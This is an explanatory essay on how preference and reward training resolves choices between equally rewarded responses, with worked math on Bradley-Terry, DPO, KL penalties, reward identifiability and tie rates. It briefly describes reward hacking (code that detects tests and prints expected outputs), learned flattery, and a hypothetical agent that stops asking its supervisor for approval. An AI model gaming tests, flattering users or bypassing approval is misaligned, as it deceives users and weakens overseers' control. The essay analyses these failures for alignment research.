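# How AI Training Settles Choices Between Equally Rewarded Behaviors, and Whether Unintended Values Enter That Way

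## Ties, near-ties and questions the training data never ask

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its developers shape much of its behavior by having people or programs score its responses, and an algorithm then adjusts the network to make high-scoring responses more likely. But two responses can earn the same score, or scores so close that the gap means little, and some properties of a response are never scored at all. The finished model will still behave one way or another in these cases, so something besides the scores must determine which. Some AI safety researchers worry that models acquire values this way that nobody chose.

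### How a language model gets its behavior

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting network can plausibly continue almost any document, but it is already far more likely to produce some phrasings, opinions and habits than others. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good responses until it answers requests instead of continuing them.

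Post-training follows pretraining. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe it as the main stage at which developers shape model behavior. They observe that its core has stayed much the same for years: developers define a single number, the reward, and train the model toward responses that earn more of it, while penalizing the model for drifting too far from where it started.

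The reward often comes from preference comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Developers usually turn these choices into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. In this model, each response has a hidden score r, and response A beats response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives A a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 about 73 percent, and a gap of 3 about 95 percent. Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network usually built from a language model, to assign scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

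Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The model in training, which researchers call the policy because it amounts to a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, writes responses; the reward model scores them; the algorithm raises the probability of the better ones. A KL penalty (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) charges the policy for moving away from the reference model, its own starting point. As Bhalla and colleagues explain, this problem has an exact solution. Writing π_ref for the reference model and β for the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

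π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference model gives response y to prompt x by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. The policy's implicit reward for a response is β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), which measures how much more probable the response has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale. The loss for each pair is −log σ(m), where m is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, and training reduces this loss by increasing m.

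Developers can often train models on mathematics and programming without raters. A program compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. In the simplest version, every response that passes gets the same reward of 1, and failures get 0.

### Four ways to leave a choice open

That last arrangement routinely produces exact ties. Suppose a coding task has two natural solutions, one with a loop and one with a recursive function, and both pass all the tests. In the formula above, the exponential factors are equal and cancel, which leaves π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B). If the reference model wrote loops three times as often as recursion, so does the ideally trained policy. The model's old habit is the tie-breaker here, meaning that it settles a choice the training signal leaves open. A self-described beginner also observes, in the forum post *Calibrating indifference*,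 that the KL penalty pulls the model back toward its default patterns, including random ones. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, though, and may divide the probability quite differently.

In a near-tie, the rewards differ by so little that a small bias or some noise could have reversed their order. Suppose the reward model scores a cautious answer 0.1 higher than a bold one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap corresponds to raters choosing the cautious answer 52.5 percent of the time. But the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the cautious answer over the bold one by exp(0.1/β), which is about 7.4 when β is 0.05. A preference that could easily be mistaken for chance among the raters therefore becomes a strong tendency in the model. The tendency is just as strong if the 0.1 came from a quirk of the reward model rather than from the raters.

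A silent feature is a property of responses about which the training signal carries no information. Suppose raters build a preference dataset by comparing answers to cooking questions for accuracy and clarity, and one response in every pair is plainly better. Suppose also that the two responses in each pair always treat the use of animals in the same way. The dataset then has no ties and no noise, but it contains no information about how much weight the model should give to animal welfare. In the simplified setting that Moya and colleagues analyze, the reward gap between two responses is a weighted sum of the differences in their features. A feature that never differs within a pair contributes zero to every gap, so the loss does not depend on its weight, and training leaves that weight unchanged. In real networks, features share parameters, so learning one feature's weight may shift another's,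 but the data still do not determine what the silent feature's weight should be.

So the number of tied labels in a dataset is a poor measure of how much the dataset leaves undecided, because labels, whether strict or tied, cover only the pairs someone thought to compare.

In the remaining case, two goals agree on every training example but differ elsewhere. For example, a customer-service model might be trained only on cases in which following the company's manual is also the best thing for the customer. "Follow the manual" and "do what is best for the customer" then lead to the same response every time and earn the same reward. They lead to different responses only when the manual is wrong, and no training case is like that, so more data of the same sort cannot distinguish between them. Machine-learning researchers use the term underspecification for the general condition in which many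 different models do equally well on the training distribution but behave differently outside it.

Some questions go unanswered because of how raters are asked, and covering more cases would not fix that. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study priorities that concern a decision rule as a whole. For example, a person may want harms not to fall disproportionately on one group. Whether sparing a particular group in one case serves that aim depends on what the rule does in all the other cases, so a comparison of two outputs on one input cannot express it. Flanigan and Si prove that such comparisons cannot reveal the most strongly global priorities at all, even to a learner who knows in advance that they might exist. Their examples are mainly cases such as trolley problems and organ allocation, but the result carries over to language models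 because it concerns what a learner can infer from comparisons. Someone might want a chatbot not to nudge millions of users toward the same opinion, for instance, and no single answer can satisfy or violate that wish.

### Indifference, incomparability and disagreement

Suppose a hundred raters compare A with B and split fifty-fifty. The Bradley-Terry model assigns A and B equal scores, but the split could have at least three causes. The raters may not have cared and chose at random. Each rater may have felt torn between two serious considerations and answered more or less arbitrarily. Or fifty may firmly prefer A and fifty firmly prefer B. It is clearly harmless for the trained AI to do either only in the first case.

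If raters firmly disagree, asking them again would show it, because each would repeat the earlier answer. Telling indifference from being torn requires a different test, which philosophers call the small-improvement argument. It compares B with A+, a slightly but definitely better version of A. If A and B were exactly equal in value, A+ must be better than B. If the rater still prefers neither, A and B were not equal. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one.

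Some people reject this conclusion, arguing that one career may be better, or the two may be equal, and we know too little to tell. Chang (2002) replies in *The Possibility of Parity* with a case about taste. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what relevant fact you could be missing about how the drinks taste to you. The reply is weaker for careers, where we clearly do lack facts, and Chang concedes that a skeptic could accept the conclusion for drinks but resist it for careers. Other philosophers hold that "better than" is vague and that hard cases are borderline ones, like a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not.

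Chang's own proposal is that there is a fourth way for things to compare, besides better, worse and equal: they can be on a par. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are not equally creative either, but it would be odd to say that no comparison is possible. To support this, Chang imagines a row of sculptors, each slightly worse in a single respect than the one before, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one whom Mozart clearly surpasses. Mozart is comparable with the last in the row. If one small step in one respect can't destroy comparability, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. (Critics have attacked that premise, which does look rather like the premise that one hair never makes the difference between bald and not bald.)

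Who is right matters for training mainly because it determines whether more information would help. Better-informed raters could settle the choice if the current raters are merely ignorant, but not if the options are on a par or incomparable. In those last two cases, a single reward number misdescribes the situation. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that any global reward function presupposes completeness, the assumption that of any two options, one is better or they are equal. If A and B each score 5 and A+ scores 5.1, then A+ must beat B. With the numbers used earlier, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favor of A+ by 7.4, even though a thoughtful person would still have no preference between A+ and B. Chang made a similar complaint for general readers in the New Statesman (2021), that AI design assumes either that one option is better or that they are equal and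 a coin flip will do.

Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference from conflict by tracking separately how strongly a person's priorities favor A and how strongly they favor B. In one of their examples, a trolley is about to hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, and in another the choice is between one's mother and a thousand strangers. As an illustration, the evidence for the two options might be 0.02 and 0.01 in the first case and 0.45 and 0.44 in the second. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, which is 0.01 in both cases. In Flanigan and Si's model, a low total means indifference, and a high total with a relatively small difference means conflict. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when the report did not distinguish indifference from conflict.

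Preference datasets for AI alignment mostly require raters to pick a winner, even when they have no preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes from this that current alignment procedure is "flawed from the start". That seems too sweeping. If raters who see no difference choose at random, the resulting noise tends to average out over many pairs. But if they go by a convenient cue, such as length or a confident tone, the data record a preference that no rater would defend, and the Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish it from a real one. Statisticians have had versions of the model that allow ties since the 1960s, so developers could stop forcing a choice. A "tie" option would still not separate raters who find two responses equally good from raters who cannot compare them.

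### Picking and choosing

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing" is the standard treatment of how to act when reasons run out. In their terms, we choose when differences in our preferences determine what we take, and we pick when our preferences are symmetrical and we take something anyway. Ullmann-Margalit describes a bowl of identical candies from which you may take just one, and quotes Leibniz's view that among absolutely indifferent things "there can be no choice". People still take one, and according to Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, they do so by falling back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Sunstein writes in *Picking vs. Choosing* that life "is pervaded by picking."

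A shopper facing rows of near-identical soup cans may settle on always taking the left-hand one. In *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, Pettigrew points out that an observer who saw only the behavior would wrongly infer a preference for left-hand cans, when the shopper adopted the rule out of indifference. Similarly, if a language model reliably gives one of two equally rewarded answers, that regularity alone doesn't show that the model values anything. The model's case is more worrying, though, because the shopper knows the rule is for soup, whereas training stores its tie-breakers in the same weights that produce everything else the model does, and nothing marks them as conveniences.

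Arbitrary picking also isn't always appropriate. Wang contrasts a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, where a coin toss would be fine, with the dilemma of Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. A coin toss seems unfitting in the student's case. For this reason, institutions sometimes choose a tie-breaker deliberately. In Pettigrew's account of Ullmann-Margalit, the presumption of innocence works like the rule about soup cans, in that it determines what a court does when the evidence is balanced. But the legal rule has a substantive justification, which is that wrongful acquittals are considered better than wrongful convictions. AI developers can do something comparable, for instance by adding tied pairs with balanced labels to the preference data, but only if they notice that the question is open.

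### When the signal points the wrong way

Two better-known training failures look like open choices from outside. One is a wrong reward: raters prefer flattery, so the reward model scores it highly and the policy learns to flatter. The other is reward hacking, where the policy finds responses that earn a high reward without doing the task, such as code that detects the tests and prints the expected outputs. In both cases the reward signal favors the bad behavior, so optimizing harder makes the behavior worse. In an open choice, the signal favors neither option. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the policy would lose reward if it dropped the behavior. A policy that flatters would lose reward, as would one that cheats on tests and cannot solve the task honestly, but the policy that prefers loops to recursion would not.

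Spurious features, which go along with good answers in the training data without making them good, blur the boundary. Moya and colleagues distinguish two ways DPO comes to rely on them. Preferred responses may have more of the feature on average, as when they tend to be longer. Or the feature may be correlated with something that does matter, and so become predictive itself. Both routes depend on the distribution the data come from, so collecting more comparisons from the same source does not remove the reliance. If the feature tracks quality perfectly, the choice between relying on it and relying on quality is fully open, because every mixture of the two fits the data equally well. When the match is looser, the loss may favor a particular amount of reliance, in which case the choice is no longer fully open. Bhalla and colleagues use "underspecification" more broadly than above, for rewards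 that contain such unintended factors.

### The argument in four steps

The case for thinking that unintended values enter through open choices runs as follows.

1. Training by reward or by preference comparison leaves many choices between behaviors open.
2. Something other than the designers' intent settles them: the model's earlier habits, the leanings of the learning algorithm, features that happen to accompany good answers, or chance.
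3. Some of the resulting tendencies amount to values.
4. Those values carry over to new situations in ways that nobody chose.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already says something close to part of this. It writes in its published constitution for the models that aspects of Claude's character will likely not fit the vision in the document, and that training may unintentionally produce flawed values. It adds, about shaping Claude's identity, that "even inaction is a kind of action". These statements acknowledge the outcome but give little support to the idea that it comes from ties between equally rewarded behaviors. Anthropic blames flawed specifications and flawed training methods, which could just as well mean rewards that favor the wrong behavior.

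Each step can fail on its own. The first is trivially true of word choice, but it is interesting only if it also holds for consequential choices. One could object to the second that developers choose their base model knowing roughly what its habits are, so a tie broken by a sensible habit reflects their intent by default. As the example of the shopper and the soup cans suggests, a tendency left behind by a tie-breaker (a residual disposition) may be stable without being a value, which would defeat the third step. A disposition that did count as a value might still stay confined to situations like those in training, which would defeat the fourth. Even if all four steps hold, the values that get in this way need not be bad. A tie-breaker could favor kindness or something worse, and the argument doesn't establish how likely either is.

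## How much preference data and rewards leave undecided

The first step of the argument is that training leaves many choices open. Part of this can be proved, because we can work out exactly which reward functions fit a given kind of data equally well. But the proofs cover every possible reward function, including absurd ones, so it also helps to count how often raters decline to pick a winner in practice.

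### Adding a constant changes nothing

Because a Bradley-Terry prediction depends only on the gap between two scores, adding 10 to both scores does not alter it. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) depends only on the prompt x. Then

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so no number of comparisons can determine the prompt-dependent term c(x). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that a reward model's raw score is therefore not an absolute measure of quality. If a chatbot's answers score 11 on a question about tides and 3 on one about tax law, the scores don't show that it is better at answering questions about tides.

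This ambiguity is harmless for training. In the formula for the optimal policy, the constant multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes that factor. DPO even depends on this, because the reward that corresponds to a given policy includes a term that depends only on the prompt and is very hard to compute. In the derivation in *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024), that term disappears when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

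The fact that many reward functions fit the same data is a problem only for some uses of the learned reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The data are enough for a given use only when every reward function in a group leads to the same result, since it then does not matter which one the learner finds.

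### What behavior reveals about reward

Researchers ran into the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm observes an expert and looks for a reward function under which no other behavior would earn more reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterized the full set of such functions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, since every policy is then equally good. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) describe the usual workaround of choosing the reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Researchers chose this tie-breaker deliberately, and it doesn't come from the expert's behavior.

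A year earlier, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had asked which changes to a reward leave the best policy alone. Their setting is a task with many steps. An agent in state s takes action a, arrives in state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and define a new reward

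R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, each state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's total reward therefore shifts by the same amount. In a maze, an agent could get a bonus for moving toward the exit and lose it for moving away, so walking in circles would gain it nothing. The prompt-dependent constant is the one-step case, with the prompt as the starting state. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, no other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive number is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

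"Harmless" here refers to the best policy, which a real training run may never reach. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes exactly the same updates as one that lacks them but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. If training stops early, a different starting point can still lead to different behavior.

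### When the environment changes

Skalse and colleagues describe another ambiguity, in which two reward functions lead to the same choices in training but different choices when conditions change. Suppose an AI agent can ask its supervisor for approval or act without asking, and in training the supervisor approves half of all requests. One reward function gives 2 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and another gives the reverse, so asking is worth 1 on average under both. If acting without asking is worth 0.8 under both, the agent asks in either case, and someone who watches only its choices can't tell which reward function it has. If a new supervisor approves 90 percent of requests after deployment, asking becomes worth 1.8 on average to an agent rewarded for approvals, which still asks, but only 0.2 to an agent rewarded for refusals, which stops asking.

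Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank every policy in a fixed environment in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of this sort of redistribution between outcomes, adding potentials, and rescaling. If the observed agent follows either of two standard models of noisy choice, in which it chooses better actions more often but not always, its behavior leaves only redistribution and potentials undecided. Neither changes how policies rank, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same.

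The guarantee disappears when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1. They prove that if the probabilities of outcomes change after training, even slightly and in a single state, rewards that fit the observed behavior can differ by as much as 1 in the new environment. A change in the discount factor has the same effect in any task where actions affect what happens next. These worst-case results show that a badly wrong reward would fit the data, not that a learner would end up with it. The result about outcome probabilities also assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome and not only on the action.

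Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. In the example, comparing an episode that ends in approval with one that ends in refusal would immediately separate the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between fragments of episodes determine the reward completely, except for transitions that can't happen in the training environment. The noise helps if raters make more mistakes when two options are close in value, because the frequency of their mistakes then reveals the size of the gap. Perfectly consistent raters would reveal only the order.

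But this requires many judgments of the same pair of answers, and real datasets rarely have them. Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, over 99.9 percent of the prompts put to any given pair had a single vote. By Lee's rule of thumb, reliably detecting a preference takes 2.63/δ² votes, where δ is the distance of the true win rate from one half. In the earlier example, raters chose the cautious answer 52.5 percent of the time, and it would take about 4,200 votes to reliably distinguish that from an exact tie. With one vote per prompt, a reward model has to estimate the size of the gap from similar pairs of answers.

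The exception for transitions that can't happen in training is also important, because a deployed model may well face situations that never arose during training. Skalse and colleagues note that if the new environment is very different, the learned reward will "mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm." More varied training is the obvious remedy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that observing behavior under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve much of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. However, someone must think of the relevant environments beforehand.

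### Knowing the learner's bias

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that no inductive bias can make a harmful ambiguity in the data harmless. They represent a learning algorithm's inductive bias as a rule that picks, for each possible body of data, one reward that fits. Suppose two possible true rewards would produce the same data but call for different behavior after deployment. The learner gets the same data in either case, so it picks the same reward, which can't be right for both.

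The theorem requires the learner to get exactly the right result for every possible true reward. If an approximate result is enough, the bias can help somewhat. A rule that picks a reward from the middle of the set of rewards that fit the data can halve the worst-case error, but no rule can guarantee an error below half the set's diameter. In most of the cases that Skalse and Abate study, the diameter is either zero, so there is no error to reduce, or so large that half of it is still too much.

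The other exception seems more relevant to language models. If we know that the true reward belongs to a limited set, and the learner only picks from that set, the ambiguity may shrink or vanish because the set may exclude some or all of the troublesome alternatives. Pretraining on human writing might work this way, by making a network much more likely to learn values that people hold. The theorem neither supports nor rules out this possibility. It also doesn't prevent us from predicting which reward a learner will pick if we understand its bias well enough, but we couldn't conclude from the data alone that the learner had picked the right one.

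### A feature that never varies

Rewards for impossible transitions may sound remote from a dataset of cooking questions, but the simple linear model behind the earlier account of silent features shows much the same thing happening there. The policy's score for a response is a weighted sum of features:

s(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + w₃φ₃(x, y).

Let φ₁ measure accuracy, φ₂ clarity and φ₃ concern for animals, and let the policy give each response a probability proportional to exp(s). DPO starts with the reference model's weights. For each training pair, write dₖ for the amount of feature k in the preferred response minus the amount in the other. The margin m in the DPO loss is then β times the sum of (wₖ − wₖ,ref)·dₖ over the features, and differentiating −log σ(m) gives

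∂L/∂wₖ = −β · (1 − σ(m)) · dₖ.

If the two responses in every pair treat animals the same way, d₃ is always 0. The gradient for w₃ is then zero at every step, whatever happens to the other weights, so w₃ keeps its value from the reference model.

Suppose the weight on concern for animals started at 0.4. If two answers differ only by one unit of that concern, the reference model favors the one showing more concern by exp(0.4) to 1, or about 60 to 40. After training on fifty thousand pairs, the policy may be far more accurate and clear, but the odds between these two answers will still be about 60 to 40. If the weight had started at −0.4, the loss would have been the same at every step, and the finished policy would have favored the answer showing less concern by the same odds.

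A separate reward model could introduce a leaning that neither the raters nor the reference model had, which is worse than preserving the old one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which developers attach a new linear layer to an existing language model and use the layer's output as the score. The layer's weights commonly start as small random numbers. If the silent feature happens to start with a weight of 0.1, the comparisons give no reason to change it, and the optimal policy amplifies each unit of the feature as strongly as it did the 0.1 gap in the earlier near-tie.

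Preference data can also fail to separate two features that both vary within pairs. If the two responses in every pair differ in accuracy by the same amount as they differ in length, each training step changes both weights equally. The data then determine the sum of the weights, but the difference between them keeps its starting value. This is the linear version of two goals that agree on every training example.

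Real training is more complicated than the linear model. Features in a deep network share parameters, and many optimizers shrink all weights slightly toward zero at each step, which would gradually erase an unused weight. A feature that varies in only a few pairs also gets a small gradient instead of none. The linear model is therefore a more reliable guide to what the data leave undetermined than to where a large network will end up.

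### How often ties occur

Published tie rates differ by a factor of more than two, mostly, it seems, because they measure different things.

| Data | What counts as a tie | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, model pairs with 200 or more decisive votes | A user's vote for neither answer; median across model pairs | 11.4% | Lee |
| The same, only pairs with a win rate within 10 points of even | As above | 21.1% | Lee |
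| A released set of Arena conversations | A user's vote for neither answer; share of all conversations | 29.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, 383,000 pairs | Identical quality scores from GPT-4 | 17.0% | Guo and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback binarized, a subset | As above | 12.1% | Guo and colleagues |

The two main Arena figures probably differ partly because they use different units. A median across model pairs weights every pair equally, however many votes it has, while a share of conversations counts every vote. Lee's requirement of 200 decisive votes may also favor lopsided matchups, since Lee finds that pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes, and ties are less common where one model is clearly better. The voting form is also a likely reason, because Arena-style sites often let users say that both answers are bad. Including those votes raises the tie count,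 though a user who rejects both answers hasn't necessarily judged them equal.

Whether two responses tie in UltraFeedback depends partly on the scoring scale. GPT-4 scored each response on several aspects, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and the dataset combines these scores into one number. A scale with finer steps would produce fewer exact ties between the same responses. Two responses with the same combined score may also differ considerably, if one is more helpful and the other more truthful.

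Lee's analysis also includes a figure from BigCodeArena, a similar site for programming, where 41 percent of model pairs had win rates within 10 points of even. This figure doesn't measure how often two programs were about equally good, because two models can split the vote evenly if each clearly wins on half the prompts.

### What happens to tied pairs

The standard format for preference data has no way to record a tie. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the typical label as a statement of which of two responses an annotator prefers. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and the survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also describe training reward models on pairs with a preferred and a rejected response. Anyone who uses this format has to drop tied pairs or pick a winner. These sources describe the standard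 method, and they don't establish how the largest developers handle ties. Guo and colleagues propose a version of DPO with a separate loss for ties.

Marking one of two equally good answers as preferred can teach the model to favor irrelevant details. Guo and colleagues give an example from the binarized UltraFeedback dataset, in which the prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both answers describe her as a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5, but the dataset marks one as preferred. The answers differ mainly in the order of the facts and in the preferred answer's closing line, "Confidence: 95%", so training on this pair rewards that order and that line.

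Training also gives such pairs substantial weight. The factor 1 − σ(m) in the gradient is 0.5 when the two responses have equal rewards, but only about 0.05 when the preferred response's reward is already higher by 3. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes, this makes training concentrate on pairs that the model can't yet separate. That is sensible if they are hard cases, but if they are real ties, training concentrates on distinctions that don't exist.

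Dropping ties avoids this and is reasonable for some purposes. Lee drops them because Lee is asking which of two models is better, and a tie favors neither. But dropping ties makes models look further apart than they are. Lee computed how far each Arena pair's win rate was from 50%. For the pair at the 10th percentile, one of the closest matchups, the distance was 13.3 points without ties and 10.5 points with each tie counted as half a vote for each side.

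A reward model loses more when ties are dropped, because it needs to learn which differences don't matter as well as which do. Suppose two answers differ only in their concern for animals, and raters call them equally good. That tie is direct evidence that the weight on concern for animals should be close to zero, at least for such prompts. If the tie is dropped and no other pair varies this feature, the data no longer constrain its weight, so the weight keeps its value from the starting model.

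### Trivial ties and serious ones

Most ties surely matter little, like the one between the two answers about Ninette de Valois, since nobody needs to decide in what order a chatbot lists her achievements. UltraFeedback's 17 percent might contain no choice of any consequence, whereas the cooking comparisons left the treatment of animals open even though none of them was a tie. I therefore think that a tie rate, whether high or low, is only weak evidence for or against the first step of the argument.

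The better support comes from cases where the undecided question is itself serious. Flanigan and Si's impossibility result covers one group of these cases, including the wish that harms be spread fairly. Another case is the invented example of the agent that asks its supervisor for approval. Its two possible rewards lead to identical choices in training, but under one of them it stops asking when the supervisor becomes more lenient.

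Tie rates don't show how common such cases are in real preference data. Researchers could learn more by listing properties people care about, such as deference to authority, willingness to take risks or political slant, and counting how often the two responses in a training pair differ on each. If they differ on political slant in only one pair in ten thousand, the votes contain almost no information about which slant raters prefer, even if the raters clearly prefer one response in every pair.

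## How reinforcement learning divides probability among equally rewarded answers

The second step of the argument holds that when training leaves a choice open, something other than the designers' intent settles it. When reinforcement learning rewards answers exactly equally, the obvious candidate is the starting model's habits. An ideally trained policy gives those answers in the same proportions as the starting model, as with loops and recursion, but real training often departs from those proportions and can turn a mild habit into a nearly universal one.

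Suppose a model has three possible responses to a math problem. A and B are different correct solutions, and C is wrong. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and a program that checks the final answer gives them rewards of 1, 1 and 0.

### The ideal policy keeps the old ratio

With a KL penalty, the goal of training is to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

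which is the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. To prove that the earlier formula for the best policy is right, write it as an equation:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. If we substitute this into J, the reference-model terms cancel, leaving

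J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. So J is highest when π = π*, and every other policy does worse. Dividing π*(A) by π*(B) then gives

π*(A)/π*(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

A and B earn the same reward, so the last factor is 1 and the ratio stays at 3 to 1 for any β. Changing β only changes how much probability C loses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that as β shrinks toward zero, the ideal policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, which here means 75 percent A and 25 percent B. This limit is the closest to the reference model of all policies that are always correct.

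*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation but emphasizes a drawback: since β has no effect on the ratio between tied answers, weakening the penalty never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. Mode collapse means that a model narrows its output to a few of the many acceptable responses. When two answers are exactly tied, the ideal policy does not add to this narrowing, but it keeps the starting model's preference between them, and a language model may favor one long response over another by a factor of thousands.

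### Plain gradient ascent favors the common answer

Without the penalty, the objective does not determine how a policy splits probability between A and B. A policy that always answers A earns an average reward of 1, and so does any mixture of A and B. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states that every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response, which is false whenever two responses are correct. If training ends with a policy that gives only one of them, the cause must be the course of training rather than the objective.

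To follow that route, give each answer an adjustable number θ, called a logit, and let π_i = exp(θ_i)/S, where S is the sum of exp(θ) over all the answers. This is the softmax function, which language models use to turn logits into probabilities. The derivative of π_k with respect to θ_i is π_k(1 − π_k) when k = i and −π_k π_i otherwise. Gradient ascent on the average reward r̄ = Σ π_k r_k, with very small steps and no sampling noise, therefore moves each logit at the rate

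dθ_i/dt = π_i (r_i − r̄).

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) traces collapse to the factor π_i in this equation. The factor appears because the policy learns from its own responses, so it reinforces a common answer more often than a rare one. In the example, r̄ starts at 0.4. A's logit rises at 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's at 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, while C's falls at 0.24. A's lead over B grows even though both earn the same reward.

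The difference exp(−θ_A) − exp(−θ_B) stays constant during training, so we can work out exactly where training ends. By the chain rule, exp(−θ_A) changes at the rate −exp(−θ_A) · π_A · (1 − r̄). Since π_A = exp(θ_A)/S, this simplifies to −(1 − r̄)/S, and exp(−θ_B) changes at the same rate.

We can start each logit at the logarithm of its answer's probability, so that exp(−θ_A) is 3.33 and exp(−θ_B) is 10. Then exp(−θ_B) always exceeds exp(−θ_A) by 6.67. Since exp(−θ_A) cannot go below zero, exp(−θ_B) cannot go below 6.67, so B's logit can never rise above log 0.15. A's logit has no such ceiling. If it leveled off, B's would too, and so would C's, because the three rates always sum to zero. C would then keep a fixed share of the probability, which would hold r̄ below 1 and keep A's logit rising, contradicting the assumption that it had leveled off. A's logit therefore grows without limit while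 B's stays bounded, and A ends up with all the probability.

| Policy | A | B | C | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3 to 1 |
| Ideal policy with KL penalty, β = 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% | 3 to 1 |
| Ideal policy with KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 74% | 25% | 1% | 3 to 1 |
| Gradient ascent without penalty, when C has fallen to 1% | 95% | 4% | 1% | 24 to 1 |
| Gradient ascent without penalty, in the limit | 100% | 0% | 0% | no limit |

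The third and fourth policies are equally accurate, so checking only accuracy would not reveal the difference between them. B's probability first rises from 10 to about 12 percent, because probability moves from C to both correct answers, and then declines.

For tied answers, the winner's lead grows more slowly than the exponential rate Sinha and colleagues describe. The push on A's logit is π_A(1 − r̄), which shrinks as the model makes fewer errors. In this example, B's share eventually falls like one over the square root of training time, so a training run of ordinary length would still leave B with some probability.

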